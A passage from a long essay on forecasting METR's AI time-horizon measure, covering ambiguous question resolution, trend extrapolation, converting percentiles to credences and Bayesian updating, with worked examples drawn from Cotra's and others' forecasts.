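For Manifold's thresholds, the change in tasks matters most between 16 and 27 hours. The January task set can't reliably support a YES on "over 20 hours" or "over 24 hours", but the November tasks can. Those two answers therefore depend on whether the judge accepts the November figure as the quantity traders were betting on in February. Naming Time Horizon 1.1 in the question would have avoided this problem, but the question would then have relied on a test that stopped working in May.

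### Growth rates are sturdier than levels

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. As ErnestScribbler found, errors in those times can shift the horizons a great deal but hardly change the doubling time. The reason is simple algebra. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, each measured horizon is c · h instead of h, and

ln(c · h) = ln c + ln h

The line moves up by ln c, and its slope stays the same. Counting people's failed attempts has a similar effect, because the people who failed would often have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler took these attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%.

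An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short, so the measured horizons of recent models would also be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

METR worries about an error in the other direction. It estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest probably do so partly because their lengths were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

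Other reasonable choices move that model's horizon just as much. Excluding the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public lowers it from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public tasks about optimizing machine learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The horizon would also have dropped, to 9 hours, if METR had recorded a success on every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. This would happen even though the model would have done better, because removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. With either change, a question asking whether the horizon is over 10 hours would resolve NO instead of YES.

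Both also lie well inside the published 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is so wide because the test had few tasks the model could not solve. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which leaves only five for locating the upper limit of its ability. Adding tasks would help far more than running the same ones more often, which would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

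Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than a change of tasks does. The January edition shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, twice the largest change that ErnestScribbler found. Still, the November change seems to have had little effect on the recent rate. A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, and *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated about the same from the January edition. The two estimates cover different models and periods, so the match may be partly luck.

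Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of the horizon are harder for AI than others, which limits the meaning of even a reliable growth rate. This matters less for the 2026 records, because the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mainly changes the horizons of GPT-4-era models. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's. But they also warn that longer tasks, if anyone manages to build them, may bring new flat or steep stretches. If there is a flat stretch beyond 30 hours, a model could double its horizon there with a small improvement, and a forecast that extended the old trend would be too low.

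### When no figure arrives

A measurement can also disappear. AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI persuasion from "medium" to "high". Persuasion was one of four kinds of risk that OpenAI rated under a safety policy from 2023. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the rating would rise. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the policy, and the question resolved as "N/A", according to Epoch AI. OpenAI raised its ratings for the other three risks.

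The 40% forecast can't be scored, so the forecasters' work on that question was wasted. OpenAI, whose rating they were forecasting, also decided whether the rating would continue. I know of no evidence that it dropped the category to avoid a "high" rating, but a careful forecaster would have had to consider that possibility in advance.

In their late 2025 poll, METR's own staff gave only about a 60% chance of an unambiguous resolution, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and it was not certain that any of its plans for adding more would work. The record was still under three hours at the time, and about half of the respondents were technical researchers. The November figure of 27 hours falls between the poll's two thresholds, 16 hours (68%) and 32 hours (29%).

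Both percentages assumed that METR would still publish a comparable figure. That assumption matters because METR is more likely to lose the ability to measure horizons if models improve very quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the true horizon exceeds 32 hours in half of the cases in which METR publishes nothing comparable. Those cases add 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 to the 0.17 for a published horizon over 32 hours. The forecaster's probability that the true horizon exceeds 32 hours is then 0.37, not 0.29.

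The same reasoning gives the credence to enter when a missing figure annuls the question. Let p be the probability of YES, a the chance of annulment if the true answer is YES, and b the chance of annulment if it is NO. Since only the remaining cases get a score, the forecaster should report

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Suppose p = 0.7, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and there are 100 such questions. The true answer is YES for 70 of them, and annulment removes 35 of those. The true answer is NO for the other 30, and annulment removes 6 of those. Of the 59 questions left, 35 resolve YES, so the forecaster should report 35/59, or about 0.59. If a missing figure meant NO instead, the forecaster should report 0.35, even though their opinion about AI would be the same.

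If annulment is equally likely either way, a equals b, the factors cancel, and the forecaster should report 0.7. Even a high chance of annulment doesn't distort the reported credence unless a and b differ. When they do, a reader who sees 0.59 can't recover the 0.7 without knowing both rates. A question's author can help by asking a second question about whether the first will be annulled, and by asking forecasters how their answer to the first would change if it were.

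A rule that keeps the strongest results from being left out is even better. For example, the rewritten METR question counts a lower bound as the estimate.

A fallback is even more important over long periods. Gil points out that a question relying on a media outlet becomes ambiguous if the outlet closes, unless the author has specified a fallback. Metaculus recommends replacing the vague question of when the United States will collapse with one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The new question is much clearer, but it assumes that someone will still publish the report in 2050, using a similar scoring scale.

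### The wording or the intent

When the measurement changes and the criteria don't cover the change, the judge can follow the literal wording or consider what the question's author was trying to find out. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares this choice with two traditions in accounting. American standards rely on detailed rules written in advance, while international ones rely more on principles that people apply as cases come up.

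The argument for resolving a question by its literal wording is that the wording is the only thing all forecasters share. They can't be expected to guess what the question's author would have wanted in a situation nobody foresaw. A judge who can appeal to the author's intent can also choose, even unintentionally, the answer that suits their own view of AI. And a platform that reinterprets its criteria loses its users' trust. One forecaster became much less comfortable with Polymarket, a real-money betting site, after it had, in their opinion, changed the terms of a market on a US election.

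Resolving a question literally can also give an answer nobody wanted. After writing *Systematizing Epistemics*, its author gave the example of a question on whether the US Congress would pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280. If Congress put the same text into a larger bill and passed that, the literal answer would be NO, even though the law had changed as the forecasters expected. The author would rather ask about "a bill such as H.R. 2280", which is less exact but closer to what people want to know.

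More detailed rules don't necessarily solve this. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argued that complexity is the real problem, because every added condition makes it more likely that the rules and the headline will lead to different answers. Most people read the headline, so someone who sees "Will METR report a 24-hour time horizon?" may not notice a clause about which edition counts.

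Naming a source doesn't always settle what a question's wording means. A Metaculus question on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election was to resolve on the official results from the country's electoral council "or other credible sources". The council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition published tally sheets showing that its candidate had won. Metaculus resolved the question to Maduro. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* considers this correct given the wording, but notes that the wording seems to assume that the council is credible.

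A sensible compromise is to follow the wording where it is clear, even if the result is disappointing, and to use intent where the wording is ambiguous. But people disagree about what is clear. One forecaster had seen a question that seemed completely unambiguous to its author but still confused another reader.

The compromise handles the METR cases fairly well. "The longest METR time horizon" leaves open whether a withdrawn figure counts, so the judge may consider the intent, and hardly anybody wants a question to resolve on a known mistake. The November tasks are harder to judge, but I would count them because METR still measures difficulty by how long a skilled person needs and published the results as an update of the same chart.

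One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested a more radical change, which is to measure long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. A project that takes one person a month might take a team a week. If METR adopted this measure and kept the name "time horizon", a judge who read the question literally might accept the new figures, and a 24-hour threshold would become much harder to reach. A judge who went by the question's intent would convert the figures back to one person's time or annul the question.

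### Resolution councils

If resolving a question requires judgment, its author can at least decide in advance who will judge it. A resolution council is a group of experts who agree to settle questions that no published figure can answer. Parallel, the group behind the dictionary of AI terms, set one up for AI forecasting. Its members were volunteer researchers with technical knowledge of AI, and any forecasting project could send them a question. Parallel planned to keep a public list of verdicts, and said it could pick members at random to vote on each case if many people joined.

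The council was meant mainly for counterfactual questions. Suppose somebody predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only by playing against itself. The methods very probably existed by 2020, but nobody had built the program, so the literal answer is NO. A council could instead decide whether it was more than 95% confident that someone with a stated budget could have built one with the technology of 2020. Forecasters could then focus on the technology without having to predict whether anyone would think the project worthwhile.

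METR's gaps are of the same kind. A council could have judged in August whether Claude Opus 4.7 would have beaten the record if METR had measured it. For the persuasion question, it could have decided whether OpenAI's models met the 2023 definition of "high" risk. It could also judge whether a new set of tasks is close enough to the old one for the results to count.

Forecasters also have to predict the council's decision, as they would with any judge who has wide discretion. This works when the experts' verdict is easy to foresee once the facts are known, as it probably is for Othello. It works much less well for a time horizon near a threshold. Experts who see a model complete several week-long projects can confidently say that it has passed eight hours, but I doubt they could tell 22 hours from 26 when METR's own interval for a single model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A question that may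 go to a council should therefore let it annul close cases, and forecasters should remember that these annulments, too, may be more common on one side of the threshold.

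## How can a first credence be set from a growth trend?

Most people who forecast METR's time horizon start by extending the past trend. Ajeya Cotra did this in her forecast for the end of 2026, which appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January, and she later published the arithmetic behind it. She remembered the long-run trend as two doublings a year, which would take the record at the time from about 5 hours to 20. She thought growth might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

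### The choice of period

By March Cotra thought the forecast too low and did the extrapolation more carefully. For the trend from 2019 to early 2025, which doubles every 212 days, a year's growth from 5 hours gives

5 · 2^(365/212) = 5 · 3.3 ≈ 16 hours

She also tried two faster rates, one for the period since 2024 and one for 2025 alone.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | 5 hours on 1 January 2026 | 5 hours on 24 November 2025 |
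|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 16 h | 19 h |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 h | 53 h |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 h | 68 h |

The last column corrects a mistake that Cotra noticed in her own reasoning. A model's horizon is dated from its release, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, so the trend runs for 37 more days, which adds between 3 and 14 hours.

The choice of period changes the forecast much more than the uncertainty in the fitted line does. In METR's original edition, the doubling time since 2019 has a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days, which gives a time horizon of 16 to 24 hours after a year. The same edition's doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, which gives 51 hours. A forecaster who reports only the interval for the trend since 2019 therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

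In the same post, Cotra used a different period to forecast another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. The top score was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what one more year at that rate would give. Using the recent rate for the time horizon as well would have given her a forecast of 54 hours.

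She concluded that she should have used the previous year's trend instead of the previous seven years'. That is reasonable advice for 2026, but it would not have helped much a year earlier. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Extending the 2024 rate through 2025 gives 3.9-fold growth, and the historical rate gives 3.3-fold. The actual doubling time was 3.5 months, which gives nearly 11-fold growth.

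A single year also contains few record-setting models, so a trend fitted to it is unstable. The same post put the doubling time for 2025 so far at 135 days, a rate at which 5 hours would grow to 33 hours in a year. By the end of 2025, the estimate for that year had fallen to about 107 days, which would turn 5 hours into 54.

### From quantiles to credences

Cotra's three figures are enough to calculate a credence for any threshold. The arithmetic is easier in doublings than in hours, because an error in a growth rate multiplies the result. The base-2 logarithms of 15, 24 and 40 are 3.91, 4.58 and 5.32. These are almost evenly spaced, so a bell curve centred on 4.58 fits them well.

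On any bell curve, the 20th and 80th percentiles are 0.84 standard deviations from the centre. The standard deviation, or spread, is therefore

spread = (5.32 − 3.91) / (2 × 0.84) ≈ 0.84

It is a coincidence that the two numbers are the same. The credence that the horizon will be over K hours is then

1 − Φ((log₂ K − 4.58) / 0.84)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Spreadsheets have a function for it. For 32 hours, log₂ K is 5, the fraction is 0.5 and the credence is 31%. For 16 hours the credence is 76%.

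| Threshold | Cotra, January | Manifold, early February | METR staff, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 16 h | 76% | 71% | 68% |
| Over 20 h | 62% | 53% | |
| Over 24 h | 50% | 34% | |
| Over 32 h | 31% | | 29% |
| Over 40 h | 19% | 14% | |
| Over 50 h | 10% | 5% | |

The curve gives 19% for 40 hours instead of Cotra's 20% because her figures are not quite evenly spaced. A curve fitted to the METR staff averages has a median of 22 hours and a spread of 0.98, so the staff as a group expected slightly less progress than Cotra and were less certain.

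Cotra wrote that her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, and that it would probably be around 40 hours "in 'reality'". So the 19%, which comes from the upper half of her curve, is closer to a credence about what AI can do than to one about what METR will publish.

Some forecasts are too lopsided for a single bell curve. Cotra's median for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. The 80th percentile is 1.45 doublings above the median, while the 20th is only 0.87 below it. A simple remedy is to use a separate spread for each half of the curve, in this case 1.72 doublings for the upper half and 1.04 for the lower. This gives a 31% probability that revenue exceeds $200 billion, compared with 27% from a single curve with the average spread.

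### What the spread has to cover

Cotra chose her percentiles by judgment. A forecaster can also build the spread from its parts, which makes it harder to forget one.

The first part is the true growth rate. Cotra's three trends correspond to 1.7, 3.1 and 3.4 doublings a year. A wrong rate matters more when the deadline is further away. An error of half a doubling a year changes the answer by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 2 after two.

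The growth rate can also change before the deadline. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months until the end of June and every 7 months after that, it reaches 30 hours by the end of the year instead of 54. If the slowdown comes at the start of October, the horizon reaches 40 hours.

The spread should also include measurement error. METR's first 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the January edition narrowed it to 170 to 729. METR (2026) says its intervals often extend a factor of 2 in both directions. Some of this error cancels out when METR tests two models on the same tasks, but not when the tasks change, and in January METR was already working on a new set.

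A record figure is also more likely to be too high than too low, because among several models of similar ability, the one with the luckiest measurement is likely to hold the record. Starting from the fitted line's value on the day of the record avoids this problem.

The last part is how many models METR measures in time. METR added new models to its page on nine dates in 2025 and on six in 2026 before the series paused in May. Testing a model takes at least one or two weeks, and METR published the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, 25 days after the model's release. The record on the closing day therefore belongs to a model that is already some weeks or months old. However, a record is the highest of several noisy results, so more measurements tend to raise it. For example, if three models have the same true horizon and each measurement has an independent error with a spread of 0.3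 doublings, the highest result will be about a fifth above that horizon on average.

These parts fit into one equation:

log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + g · T + c + e

H₀ is the starting horizon, and g is the growth rate in doublings a year. T is the time in years from the release of the starting model to the release of the last record-setting model that METR measures before the deadline. The gain or loss from a change of trend is c, and e is the measurement error, both in doublings. If the parts are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the spread s of the total is approximately

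s² = (T · s_g)² + (g · s_T)² + s_c² + s_e²

where s_g is the forecaster's uncertainty about g, and so on.

The inputs in this example are invented. The starting horizon is 5 hours. Growth is 2.5 doublings a year with a spread of 0.6, and T is 0.93 years, from 24 November to the end of the following October, with a spread of 0.1. The change of trend averages zero with a spread of 0.4, and the measurement error has a spread of 0.5, about a factor of 2 either way at 95%. The centre is 2.32 + 2.5 × 0.93 = 4.65, or 25 hours. The four terms in s² are 0.31, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.25, so s is 0.89.

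The resulting credences are 53% for over 24 hours, 13% for over 50 hours and 1.2% for over 100 hours. If METR could measure without error, the spread would fall to 0.73. The credence for 24 hours would stay at 53%, but the credences for 50 and 100 hours would fall to 9% and 0.3%. A credence for a threshold near the median depends almost entirely on the centre, while one for a threshold in the tail also depends on the spread, which forecasters usually think about much less.

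The equation treats the record as a single measurement and its errors as symmetrical. A short simulation can drop both assumptions:

1. Draw a growth rate.
2. Draw whether the rate changes during the year, when it changes and by how much.
3. Draw the release dates of the strongest models, and remove those that METR won't measure in time.
4. Calculate each remaining model's true horizon, then multiply it by an error that all the models share and by another of its own.
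5. Record the highest result.

The credence is the share of results above the threshold after 10,000 repetitions. Step 3 can also include a chance that METR publishes nothing for half a year, which is roughly what happened after May.

### Constant, faster or slower growth

All of this depends on a growth rate, and people who study the same chart disagree about whether it will stay the same.

The case for a constant rate starts with METR's comparison of three curves fitted to the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve whose growth speeds up until it becomes infinite on a particular date. This result is not built into the method, because release dates are not used to calculate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Kwa and colleagues also found that, without the very short tasks, growth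 from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, and that the trend on messier, less structured tasks was similar.

METR rejects an S-shaped curve for the growth of horizons because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It also notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, the data can't rule out a ceiling not far above the current record.

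The growth rate has already changed once, so a forecaster who expects constant growth still has to choose which rate will continue. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the 3.5 months of 2025. This is the best evidence that the faster rate has lasted.

Other forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shortening. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, lowered their medians for the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Starting from 5 hours, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 23 hours after a year, which is close to Cotra's median, while 4 and 4.5 months give 40 and 32 hours. The two forecasters cited METR's new edition, new models that stayed on the fast trend since 2024, and a closer analysis of the existing data.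 These are good reasons to think that growth is already fast, but they don't show that it is still speeding up.

The main argument for expecting a growth trend to speed up is that AI now helps with AI research. METR looked for this effect inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explaining most of the speedup. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

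If growth in time horizons had sped up as much, they would now be doubling about every two months. METR's November figure for public models is much longer than that. Both findings could still be right, because a trend line fitted to a few years of models would mostly hide a recent change, and a company's unreleased models may be ahead of its public ones.

Cotra gives another reason to expect faster growth in the measured horizon. A project that takes one person several months is often a bundle of tasks that each take a few weeks, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to split up. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by keeping good records, which would sharply raise its measured horizon. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

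The case for a slowdown is mostly about computing power. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the fast growth since 2024 came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. While reinforcement learning used a small share of a company's computing power, the company could scale it up very quickly. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power, which has risen three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons used to grow at about the same rate, so the author's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

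Some readers of that post thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizons, which seemed to return to their older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. But METR's fitting method may have caused part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. According to METR, reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The preview of Claude Mythos doubled the 80% record in May. Together with the November doubling time, that result makes a slowdown in 2026 look unlikely, though it is only weak evidence about 2027.

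Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a different objection, based on figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI at work. At 80% success, an extrapolation of METR's chart put the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. This is serious evidence against treating METR's horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office. It matters much less for a question that METR's figure will resolve, because a model can keep improving on METR's tidy tasks while struggling with messier work. The comparison of growth rates also covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic.

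A forecaster who can't decide among the three cases can give each a weight. The weights below are invented, and so is the spread of 0.6 doublings within each case, which accounts for measurement error and release dates.

| Case | Weight | Median | Over 24 h | Over 50 h | Over 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the 212-day rate | 40% | 16 h | 18% | under 1% | 0% |
| The 118-day rate continues | 50% | 43 h | 92% | 35% | 2% |
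| Speed-up to 3 months | 10% | 80 h | nearly 100% | 87% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | | 63% | 27% | 4% |

Most of the 4% for over 100 hours comes from the least likely case, the speed-up. If the forecaster moves half of that case's weight to the middle case, the credence for 100 hours falls by about a third, to 2.6%, while the credence for 24 hours stays at 63%. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the slow case to the middle case raises the credence for 24 hours to 71%. The credence for a threshold near the median therefore depends mainly on how the forecaster divides the weight between the two established trends, while the credence for a distant threshold depends mainly on whether the speed-up gets 5% or 10%, a choice that hardly any data can settle.

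### Base rates and other forecasters

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. To pass 24 hours by the end of 2026, the record had to grow fivefold in about a year. In METR's original edition, it rose from 8.5 minutes in November 2023 to 29 minutes a year later and 289 minutes a year after that. It grew 3.4-fold in the first year and 10-fold in the second, so the base rate for growing at least fivefold in a year is one in two. Two cases are far too few for a precise credence, but they make 5% or 95% look overconfident.

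Trends in related quantities also help a little. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew more than 11-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a historical growth rate of only three- to fourfold a year. The two estimates don't cover the same models, but they suggest that a very fast trend in AI can last for six years and still not be the long-run rate.

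The other check is to average the credence with forecasts that other people made separately. Cotra's curve gave 50% for over 24 hours and Manifold's traders gave 34%, so the simple average is 42%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. The method matters more when one credence is close to 0 or 1. For 1% and 30%, the simple average is 15.5% and the average of log odds gives 6%, so a forecaster who uses log odds should first check that the person who said 1% had a reason for it.

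Averaging forecasts removes errors peculiar to one person, but not errors that everyone shares. Cotra, METR's staff and Manifold's traders were all looking at the same chart, and the staff poll was in the comments of the Manifold market, so their three forecasts provide much less evidence than three independent ones would. The date of each forecast also matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, a new model had nearly reached the experts' median forecast for the end of the year before the survey closed.

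When two forecasts disagree, it helps to convert the gap in probability into a difference in growth. Cotra and the traders were 16 percentage points apart on 24 hours. The traders' prices imply a median of between 20 and 21 hours, which differs from Cotra's 24 by only about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly one month's progress.

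## When and how far should a credence be revised?

A credence set in January needs a revision whenever something happens that would be more likely under one answer than under the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of YES divided by the probability of NO:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if YES) / P(evidence if NO)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives 31% to "over 32 hours" and then sees a result that is four times as likely if the answer is YES as if it is NO. The old odds are 0.31/0.69, or 0.45. Multiplying them by four gives new odds of 1.80, which is a credence of 1.80/2.80, or 64%. The same result would raise a 5% credence to 17% and a 90% credence to 97%.

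To estimate the ratio, the forecaster can imagine 100 years in which the question resolves YES and 100 in which it resolves NO, and estimate how many of each would have produced the result. Even a striking result can have a ratio close to 1. For example, Naam's finding that horizons inside OpenAI and Google fall far short of METR's chart is only weak evidence about METR's next figure, because METR's tasks would give much the same result either way.

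Each piece of evidence should count only once. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and that model's success on 14 of the 19 longest software tasks come from the same test. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by a separate likelihood ratio for each would revise the credence too far.

### Cotra's March revision

In January Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. METR then put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February, at about 12 hours. Extending that figure over the 10.8 months to the end of December gives

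12 · 2^(10.8/7) ≈ 35 hours

at a seven-month doubling time, and

12 · 2^(10.8/3.5) ≈ 102 hours

at the 3.5-month doubling time of 2025. In March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

The move from 24 to 35 hours is about half a doubling, and from 35 to 102 is about one and a half. So about three quarters of the revision comes from the faster growth rate, and the evidence for that rate already existed in January. Cotra explained that this evidence had been less salient to her than the rule of thumb of two doublings a year. Correcting an omission like this is a good reason to revise, but Bayes' rule doesn't cover it, because the rule assumes that the forecaster has already used everything known at the start.

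The new measurement itself contained little information about the growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the same tasks. Two and a half months of growth from there gives 6.8 hours at the slower rate and 8.7 at the faster one. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a spread of roughly 0.93 doublings. The 12-hour estimate is 0.82 doublings above the slower prediction and 0.46 above the faster one, so for a bell-shaped error the likelihood ratio is

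exp[(0.82² − 0.46²) / (2 · 0.93²)] ≈ 1.3

A forecaster who had thought the two rates equally likely should have raised the probability of the faster one to 57%. The estimate was surprisingly high under either rate, and too noisy to distinguish clearly between them.

Noise also limits how far the estimate of the current level should move. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster had expected about 8 hours, with a spread of 0.5 doublings. The best estimate then moves towards the measurement by a share of

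0.5² / (0.5² + 0.93²) ≈ 0.22

which gives 8.8 hours instead of 12. Extended to December, 8.8 hours becomes 26 hours at the slower rate and 74 at the faster one. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either, and she had other evidence. Agents had recently written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, and had done so better than most people expected.

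A forecaster can also check a revision by working out the likelihood ratio it implies. A bell curve fitted to Cotra's January percentiles gives only a 0.7% probability to a horizon over 100 hours. Raising that to 50% requires evidence about 140 times more likely under YES than under NO, and no evidence from February was nearly that strong. When a revision needs such a large ratio, the first credence was probably too low. In this case the 0.7% comes from the fitted curve, since Cotra gave no probability for 100 hours. If she had said 5% in January, a ratio of 19 would have been enough.

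In November, Kinniment and colleagues published a figure of up to 27 hours for public models. That is much closer to the January forecast of 24 hours (less than a fifth of a doubling away) than to 100 hours (almost two doublings away). Another six weeks of growth at their rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, would bring the figure to about 35 hours by the end of the year.

Yet the March revision was almost exactly right about the growth rate, even though that rate doesn't fit METR's estimate of 12 hours in early February. A trend that doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 27 hours on 20 November would have been at only 4.4 hours in early February. If the 27-hour model came out a month or two before November's report, the trend would have been at 5 to 6.5 hours, still about half of METR's estimate. Either that estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for AI models than old tasks that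 take humans the same time. Results for the same models on both sets of tasks would help to separate these explanations.

The November figure is therefore moderate evidence against the March guess. An error as large as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered would raise 27 hours to 62, still well short of 100. But Cotra's guess was about tasks like those in the old set, on which METR could no longer measure the best models reliably. The year also has a few weeks left. One close result doesn't show that the January method was better, since that method used a growth rate that turned out to be far too slow.

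### Revising because nothing has happened

Some credences should fall while the news is quiet. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, and p is the credence that it will happen within the whole period, the credence once only a share r of the period remains is

1 − (1 − p)^r

A 60% credence that an event will happen within a year corresponds to a constant chance of about 7% a month. If the event hasn't happened after six months, the credence should fall to 1 − 0.4^0.5, or 37%. It should fall to 20% after nine months and 7% with one month left. These revisions follow from Bayes' rule. Six months without the event are certain if the answer is NO and have a 39% chance if it is YES, so the odds of YES fall from 1.5 to 0.58.

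The formula suits events that could come at any time, such as a resignation or a surprise merger, but not a threshold that a trend will reach late in the year. Suppose the record is 5 hours in January and the threshold is 24. The record would reach 24 hours in nine months if it doubles every four months, and in almost sixteen if it doubles every seven. Neither trend reaches the threshold by the end of June, so the absence of a model above it then isn't evidence either way. The size of the record is informative, because it should be about 14 hours on the faster trend and 9 on the slower one. By November the faster trend should have crossed the threshold, so a record still below it is strong evidence for NO. A sensible credence may therefore barely change until autumn and then fall sharply.

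METR did not report time horizons for the newest models from May to November, so the lack of new figures was little evidence about AI progress. But a question that resolves on a published figure also depends on METR publishing one in time, and that became less likely with each month of the pause.

Forecasters lose accuracy when they ignore how much time is left before a question's deadline. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied the tournament that Tetlock's team won, in which most questions were about world politics. Where a question had a status quo, such as a president staying in office, the status quo held 77% of the time. On those questions, forecasters would generally have been more accurate if they had lowered their credence in a change as the deadline approached. Doing this mechanically makes forecasts worse on questions where the change does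 happen.

### What a series of revisions should look like

A forecaster can't expect to revise upwards. Suppose the evidence in the first example, the result that is four times likelier under YES, has a 40% chance of appearing if the answer is YES and a 10% chance if it is NO. Starting from 31%, the overall chance of seeing it is

0.31 × 0.40 + 0.69 × 0.10 = 0.193

If it appears, the credence rises to 64%. If it doesn't, the credence falls to 23%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

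0.193 × 0.64 + 0.807 × 0.23 ≈ 0.31

A forecaster's current probability of YES should always equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after seeing or not seeing a piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is because YES can happen either with the evidence or without it, and the probabilities of those two cases add up to the probability of YES. A forecaster who expects to be at 40% next month, on average, should already be at 40%.

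A less obvious rule follows about how much a credence should move in total. Let p₀ be today's credence and p₁ the next one. Since the average of p₁ is p₀,

average of (p₁ − p₀)² = average of p₁² − p₀²

The same is true of every later step. When all the steps are added up, the squares in the middle cancel, which leaves the average of the last credence squared, minus p₀². At resolution the last credence is 1 or 0, so its square is equal to itself, and its average is p₀. The squared revisions should therefore add up, on average, to

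p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀)

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. The credence in two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the credence drops to 0, a squared revision of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then moves to 0 or 100%, and the squared revisions add up to 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

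An invented path for an AI question might run from 31% to 45%, 38%, 64% and 80% before the question resolves YES. The squared revisions are

0.020 + 0.005 + 0.068 + 0.026 + 0.040 ≈ 0.16

compared with a benchmark of 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.21. A forecaster who instead swung from 31% to 64% and back twice before the same answer would have a total of 0.91, more than four times the benchmark. While a question is still open, the benchmark is p₀(1 − p₀) minus the same product for the current credence. At the 80% stage of the first path it is 0.21 − 0.16, or about 0.05, and the total so far is 0.12.

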